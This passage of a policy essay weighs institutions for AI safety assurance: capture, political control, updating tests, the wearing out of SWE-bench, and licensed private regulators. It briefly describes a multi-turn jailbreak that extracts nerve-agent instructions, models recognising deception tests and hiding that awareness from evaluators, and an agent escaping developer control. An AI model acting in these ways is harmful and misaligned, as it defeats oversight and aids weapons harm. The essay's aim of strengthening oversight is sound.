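- Testers may have to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answers.
- Language models can help to grade answers, but people have to check the grading carefully.

In May 2025, less than four months after the launch, the agency published a draft "starter kit" for testing applications for public comment. The kit covered false answers, undesirable content, data leaks and attempts to defeat safeguards. Singapore moved faster than ISO usually does, partly because it was writing voluntary guidance and did not need to win a vote among national standards bodies.

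The pilot supports the part of Manheim and colleagues' argument that is about learning from people who do the work. It is much weaker evidence that the resulting guidance makes AI safer, because the participants volunteered and there was no comparison group of testers working without shared guidance. The pilot also did not cover developers that refuse access to a dangerous model, since the participating organisations wanted the help.

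### Capture by industry

Companies could influence a central body through its funding, staff and board. Suppose the body employs 200 engineers at $1 million a year each and five developers share the cost equally. If one developer stops paying, the body loses the money for 40 engineers. Nguyen and colleagues compare this kind of funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

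Thomas would raise the money through a charge on companies that sell computing power, with minimum and maximum rates fixed by law. Those companies would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI, which would weaken any one developer's influence, though Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop models. Nguyen and colleagues would separate the money by purpose. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but none of their money could go towards deciding what counts as safe. Nguyen and colleagues would also tie funding to access in multi-year contracts, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one.

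Independent board members are another safeguard. Thomas wants them to outnumber industry members by two or three, with each new one winning majority support from both groups. This would produce members the industry respects, but it would also let the industry block a candidate who seemed too strict. Brundage and colleagues would bring in more people from outside both AI and auditing, who have less to gain from lenient rules but may find it harder to challenge technical claims.

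A captured body might also be too strict with newcomers. For example, large developers could support tests that are too expensive for a start-up. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute essay on the lessons of financial crises, worries that AI rules could lock in an advantage for a few established companies, and accepts self-regulation only as part of a wider system. Thomas would have the government decide which companies must join, because existing members would have an incentive to draw that line in their own favour.

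Even without a central body, developers influence assurance by choosing their assessors, setting the terms of access and sending engineers to standards committees. A central body with published funding rules could make that influence easier to see. But industry would also have more to gain from capturing it, because one favourable decision would apply to every developer.

### Political control

A government that can appoint or overrule the body can also weaken it for political reasons. This worry has grown in the United States since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which Thomas explains lets presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas would therefore make the private body itself independent. Only its own board could remove a member, and members would serve for more than four years so that no president could replace them all in one presidential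 term.

The Cato Institute objects to this solution because the Constitution requires more government supervision of a private body as its power over companies grows, and that supervision exposes the body to politics and delay. Other critics complain that such bodies have too little supervision. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) mentions an earlier article in the same newspaper that called them opaque and unaccountable, but supports one for AI because federal rules move too slowly.

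An advisory board largely avoids the constitutional problem, but a developer can ignore its advice. Brundage and colleagues instead suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could control the body. This might also help the body gain acceptance abroad. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to distrust an American body funded by American companies, and want those governments to have seats from the start. But governments may not agree on who should see classified findings, and a country that loses a dispute can leave.

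### One method and one point of failure

A central body could spread its own mistakes. Suppose it requires every assessor to use the same test for deception, and models learn to recognise that test. Every assessor would miss the same fault, and their agreement would look like confirmation. If three different tests each had an independent 30% chance of missing the fault, the chance that all three missed it would be 2.7%. In practice the tests would share some weaknesses, so the benefit of using different tests would be smaller.

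Manheim and colleagues worry about the opposite danger, that standards multiply and contradict each other and nobody has the authority to say which ones are out of date. They propose that one board maintain broad principles while assessors choose methods that fit the case. A central body could also require at least two different methods for the most serious risks. It should then publish how often their results conflict, since frequent conflict would show that neither method deserved much confidence.

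The Cato Institute favours several specialised private bodies, each overseen by an agency that already knows its subject. One for cybersecurity might report to the US cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the health department. CAISI would set a common minimum standard and decide which models the system covers. Competition could improve the tests, and the bodies could check each other's work. If one body's secrets leaked or its best staff left, the others could continue.

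But some dangers fall under several agencies, so someone would still have to examine the whole company. An AI agent that tries to escape its developer's control might break into computers, deceive staff and corrupt safety research in the same incident. Three bodies could each approve the part they examined, which would repeat the abstraction errors that Brundage and colleagues describe. Developers might also steer a model towards the most lenient body, as the Cato Institute acknowledges.

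Some functions need more centralisation than others. Incident reports are best pooled in one place, because a pattern may be visible only when most of them are together. One body also needs to decide whether to remove a bad assessor, or the firm could move to another register. Inventing tests benefits more from competition. Secret tests could stay in several secure facilities, so that a single theft would not expose them all.

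### Testing models and judging other testers

Under Hassabis's plan, the same body would test models and promote outside auditors who help it, which could create a conflict. Suppose the body passes a model, and an outside assessor later finds that the model helps people make weapons. To accept the finding, the body would have to admit a mistake. If it also controls the assessor's licence, the assessor may hesitate to report the problem.

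The PCAOB avoids this conflict because it inspects auditors but does not audit companies itself. The rules for national accreditation bodies similarly forbid them to sell the services they accredit. Nguyen and colleagues want separate institutions to write safety specifications, maintain testing equipment and evaluate models. Thomas would keep the work in one organisation but separate the staff who design tests from those who enforce the rules. A single organisation is cheaper and makes sharing knowledge easier, but both groups would still answer to the same board.

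The overseer has good reason to do some testing itself, because staff who never test models will soon struggle to judge the work of those who do. Its staff could stay in practice by re-checking assessors' work or planting faults for assessors to find, without becoming responsible for approving releases. A separate government office could then decide whether a developer may release a model, so an assessor could disagree with that office without criticising the body that controls the assessor's licence.

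## How changes in rules and risks reach assessors

An AI test can become inadequate when a model gains an ability the test doesn't cover, an incident exposes a danger nobody had thought of, or a legislature amends the law the test supports. Somebody then has to notice the problem, decide that the old test is no longer good enough and write a new one. Assessors have to learn the new method, and somebody has to work out which existing certificates can still be trusted.

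### From a laboratory's finding to a new standard

Suppose that 40 chatbots hold certificates for refusing dangerous requests. Each refused at least 999 of 1,000 requests, which a laboratory sent one at a time in separate chats. In January 2027 several developers let their chatbots remember what a user said in earlier chats. On 1 March a laboratory finds that it can get usable instructions for making a nerve agent from one of these chatbots by spreading innocent-looking questions over a week. The chatbot still passes the official test because the test doesn't give it any earlier chats to draw on.

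On 8 March the laboratory reports this to a central technical body, which asks two other laboratories to try the attack on different chatbots. Both succeed, and on 22 March the body decides that the old test is no longer enough for chatbots with memory. Confirming the finding takes two weeks, but it reduces the risk of a false alarm, which would make companies pay for needless tests.

On 12 April the body publishes an interim method and notifies every approved assessor. The method adds 200 week-long conversations to the 1,000 requests. Testers need retraining because a dangerous answer may now consist of twenty pieces that each look harmless. During May, each laboratory scores the same 50 recorded conversations, and any laboratory whose scores differ widely from the others' repeats the training. From 1 June, every new assessment must use the interim method.

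Fifteen of the 40 certified chatbots have memory. On 12 April, the body marks their certificates "under review" in its public register to warn the universities and companies that rely on them. Laboratories retest all 15 by 31 August, and any that fail lose their certificates. The companies behind the other 25 chatbots do not have to do anything. The interim method expires in April 2028 unless the body renews it. Meanwhile, a standards committee works on a permanent version.

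The laboratory could also have changed its own test without telling anyone, or everyone could have waited for the committee. The table assumes that the committee starts on 1 April 2027 and takes 24 months, which is within ISO's usual range, and that assessors then have six months to adapt.

| | Assessor changes its own method | Interim guidance from a central body | Full revision of the standard |
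|---|---|---|---|
| First use of a new test | 8 March 2027 | April 2027 | April 2029 |
| All assessors use it | Perhaps never | 1 June 2027 | October 2029 |
| Existing certificates | The laboratory can recheck only its own clients | All 15 rechecked by 31 August 2027 | Rechecked by October 2029 |
| Comparing results | Only within that laboratory | Between approved assessors, but not with results from before the change | Between assessors in every country that adopts the standard |
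| Who has a say | The laboratory | The body and the people it consults | National standards bodies and anyone who comments |

Suppose two laboratories write their own memory tests for chatbots. One chatbot fails 2 of 200 conversations on the first test, and another fails 8 of 200 on the second. A buyer cannot tell whether the second chatbot is four times as dangerous or the second test is harder. If both laboratories also tested the same reference chatbot, and it failed 2 of 200 conversations on the first test and 8 of 200 on the second, the difference between the tests would explain the gap.

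Changes that assessors make themselves are the fastest, and the other two kinds of change are usually based on them. Waiting for the standard would leave 15 unreliable certificates in use for more than two years. Interim guidance seems clearly worth the loss of comparability with older results when the danger is this serious, as long as the body labels those results properly.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

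SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, shows how hard it can be to replace a test well. It consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model tries to fix each one, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after engineers filtered out flawed problems from an earlier version. Such results matter for safety because OpenAI considers models' programming ability when it decides how to handle their risks.

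The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. To find out why, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests rejected correct solutions, for example because they did not use a function name that the instructions never mentioned. If nobody could fairly solve any of the flawed problems, a perfect model would score about 84%, leaving the leading models almost no room to improve.

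Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, and Google's model needed only a problem's identification number. Nobody could say whether flawed tests lowered the score more than memorised answers raised it, so the score was a poor basis for decisions about risk.

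On 23 February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test made by Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety adopted the test for its public dashboard, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. But on 24 February, the post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reported that 15% to 24% of the test's problems were unsolvable. Its author had told the test's maintainers and received no reply.

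On 8 July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the replacement benchmark, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. The best score on the 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 70% of the tasks were sound, at least ten percentage points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks, which a model might pass by luck, from memory or because the check was too lenient. OpenAI did not name another replacement and asked others to build new tests.

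The warning was public four and a half months before OpenAI acted on it. A central body with a duty to answer such reports might have caught the problem sooner. The episode also suggests that a body should check an interim test before recommending it. OpenAI apparently did this less thoroughly in February than in July.

Even a sound test can measure too little. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's checks. This doesn't show a fixed limit on the models' ability, because they had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would. Still, an assessor who took a 60% score to mean "solves 60% of real problems" would have greatly overestimated how often the models' solutions were acceptable.

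Methods for detecting deception can stop working too. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognised who was talking to them. Newer models no longer do, though they still adapt their behaviour. An assessor who relied on the old sign could wrongly conclude that models had stopped adapting.

### Rules that can change at different speeds

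Lawmakers can make updates easier by stating the goal in the law and keeping the technical detail outside it. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the software and tests that engineers build as a third level, below the AI Act's general duties and the standards that explain them. An engineer can change a test in a day, without the European Parliament vote needed to change the Act.

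China has used a similar division. Its 2023 rules for generative AI contain broad duties, such as preventing discrimination. According to *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), a 2024 technical document turned these duties into numerical requirements. Developers must have at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. Officials can raise that figure without rewriting the rules. But a model can pass while answering one in twenty of these questions. Setting the threshold there is a decision about acceptable risk, and the public is less likely to notice it in a technical document than in a law.

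Readers can use version numbers to see which results are comparable. Epoch AI, a research group, runs its own edition of the *SWE-bench Verified* test. In February 2026 it gave models better tools and more room to work, and their scores rose significantly. Epoch AI called this version 2.0.0, retested the most important models and removed older results from its main graph. It numbered three later changes 2.0.1 to 2.0.3 because it did not expect them to affect scores. Without the change from 1 to 2, a reader could have attributed the higher scores to better models rather than better tools. A certificate should likewise state which version of a test the product passed.

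Expiry dates on certificates force a reassessment even if nobody has noticed a change. How long a certificate should last depends on what it covers. More detailed certificates generally go out of date faster, according to *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (formerly CDEI). A statement that one version of a chatbot refused 999 of 1,000 requests might be useful for a few months. A statement that the developer has a working process for retesting its chatbots could reasonably last for years, though it tells a buyer less about any particular chatbot.

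*Event-triggered reviews* deal with changes that cannot wait for the expiry date. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for the US Department of Defense in which each project has a plan for keeping its assurance up to date. A system would count as assured only while people carried out that plan, including new checks at intervals or after particular events. For the invented chatbots, the plan could list "the developer adds memory" as such an event. A list covers only the events somebody thought of in advance, so it works best with a general rule for unexpected ones.

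Laws also need reviews. California's SB 53 has the state's Department of Technology recommend updates to the law every year, taking account of new technology and international standards, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). Legislators can ignore the recommendations, but the annual schedule means that a review does not depend on a scandal.

*Transition periods* give assessors and companies time to prepare. Illinois passed its audit requirement about a year and a half before the audits start, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes that gap as time to build expertise. But when a test gets harder, a long transition lets companies get certified under the easier version just before it disappears. A central body could prevent this by making every certificate issued after the announcement expire when the old test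 does. For an urgent danger, it could skip the transition and accept that some products will have no valid certificate for a while.

### One assessment under several laws

A developer that sells its models everywhere may have to satisfy many legislatures, each of which changes its rules on its own schedule. Suppose Illinois requires an auditor to make 40 checks and another jurisdiction requires 35, with 30 checks common to both. Two separate audits would involve 75 checks. If each jurisdiction accepted the other's results for the shared checks, one auditor could satisfy both with 45.

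Some of the conditions for this exist in the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as similar enough to form a national standard in practice. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois can accept equivalent federal rules in place of its own on audits, incident reports and the reduction of catastrophic risk, and must list the rules it accepts online. No federal audit law exists yet, so developers cannot use this provision to avoid the Illinois audit.

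Recognising another jurisdiction's audits becomes harder when one jurisdiction changes its rules. If Illinois accepts a federal audit and Congress later weakens it, Illinois's own requirement weakens too, without a state vote, unless the state notices and changes its list of accepted audits. Illinois could avoid this by recognising one dated version of the federal rules, but then it would need a new decision to accept even an improvement. For audits of catastrophic risk, the control this gives each legislature seems worth the extra paperwork, although automatic recognition is more convenient for companies.

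### Sandboxes as a source of evidence

Incidents reveal bad rules only after someone has been harmed. A *regulatory sandbox* can provide evidence earlier by letting a company try out a new product under a regulator's supervision, often with temporary relief from some legal duties. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions have since copied the idea. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe the AI Act as the first EU law that requires member states to set up sandboxes.

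Suppose a company brings hiring software to a national sandbox and finds that a required robustness test rejects good products. The national authority reports this to the EU's AI Office and to the board of member-state representatives, which compare it with reports from elsewhere. If the same problem keeps appearing, the Commission can change its guidance or propose an amendment. One company's experience is rarely enough to change a rule, so sandbox results are most useful when combined.

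Combining test results is difficult if every country tests differently. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues therefore want shared *technical sandboxes*, testing environments with common tools and methods. Companies could use them for self-assessments, and notified bodies could use them for official ones. A regulator could then combine results from several countries without working out how each laboratory had measured them.

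Companies have been wary of sandboxes because they fear that relief under the AI Act will not protect them from penalties under other laws, such as the rules for medical devices, and there are few success stories to reassure them. The evidence from sandboxes may also be one-sided, because a company that knows its product is unsafe has little reason to invite a regulator to watch. Sandboxes are therefore more useful for finding unclear or needlessly strict rules than for finding the worst products.

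### The cost of frequent change

An assessor has to spend money on each new method before earning any from it, because staff need training, engineers have to write software, and trial runs use computing power. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge. OpenAI paid for them with credits. An assessor without such help might not have been able to investigate, but relying on it gives the developer some influence over how much work the assessor can do.

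Frequent changes to tests could drive small laboratories out of a market that already has too few assessors, because they have fewer clients to share the cost. If adopting a new test costs any laboratory $100,000, one with 50 clients can recover this by charging each of them $2,000, but one with five clients would have to charge $20,000. With four new tests a year, those charges would rise to $8,000 and $80,000. Small developers would also suffer, since a retest costs a company with one modest product about as much as it costs a company with a billion users.

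A central body can reduce the burden of updates by writing the software once and giving it to everyone. It can also save routine improvements for one or two fixed dates a year and change methods immediately only when the danger justifies it. Exempting unaffected products helps too, as it did for 25 of the 40 invented chatbots. Frequent updates are still burdensome even with these measures, and a body that hears mainly from assessors and developers may give that burden too much weight. People who would be hurt by an outdated test seldom know it exists.

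AI may make some of the checking cheaper. In its review of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI used AI agents to inspect suspicious tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review in which five engineers examined each suspicious task found 249. The agents missed some faults, especially tests that were too lenient, but a small laboratory could afford to run such a check much more often than it could hire five engineers.

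### Letting licensed regulators compete

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubt that any central authority can update technical rules fast enough. They first proposed an alternative in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators. Each AI company, including Anthropic, would have to hire one. Besides assessing their clients, these regulators could write rules for them, monitor them and fine them.

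For the chatbots with memory, the government's goal might be that no chatbot gives an untrained person significant help with a chemical weapon. A private regulator that discovered the week-long attack could change its methods the same day, because its licence would depend on the outcome rather than on any particular test. Other private regulators might instead restrict what a chatbot may remember. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of profit to attract investors and engineers who would never join a government agency.

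A regulator could hold licences in several countries. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven regulators check facial recognition for fairness, some by examining the training data, some by testing the results and one with panels of people. Each country licenses the ones it trusts. A company that hires a regulator licensed in Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates can sell in all three, even though the countries have never agreed on a common standard and may set different targets.

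Several US proposals resemble this model, including the FRONTIER Act's system of IVOs. Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

One objection is that companies could switch to the most lenient regulator, as they can with assessors, and cause a race to the bottom. The Institute for Law & AI makes a version of this argument and would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, although an insurer loses no more than the policy limit.

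Hadfield and Clark answer that private regulators would compete on cost and convenience but not on safety, because any regulator that missed the government's targets would lose its licence. Officials would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and the regulators would have a reason to expose rivals that cheated. Hadfield and Clark accept that this fails if the government does not supervise the regulators properly. They point out that credit-rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and that the FAA's supervision of Boeing was badly underfunded.

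This answer is convincing where officials can count the outcomes. If self-driving cars overseen by one regulator crash twice as often as those overseen by another, officials will see it in a few months of accident records. The answer is less convincing for catastrophes, which are rare. Suppose that a careful regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a lax regulator's clients have a 3% chance. After five years, the careful regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lax one has an 86% chance, so a government that looked only at outcomes would usually renew both licences.

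In Hadfield and Clark's example of biological weapons, an expert group would assess regulators' methods rather than count disasters. It would decide whether a regulator's methods justified "high confidence" that a model was safe from the best current attacks, and would keep raising its requirements as attacks improved. Private regulators would still invent the methods, but the group would have to judge them and notice when they stopped working, which is much of what a central technical body would do.

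There may also be too few frontier developers to support a competitive market. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored California's SB 813, concedes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that a competitive market suits voluntary checks of ordinary harms better than compulsory checks of catastrophic ones. For ordinary harms, such as unfair hiring software, there are many more companies to assess and officials can measure the results, so competing regulators would have a better chance of improving on central guidance.
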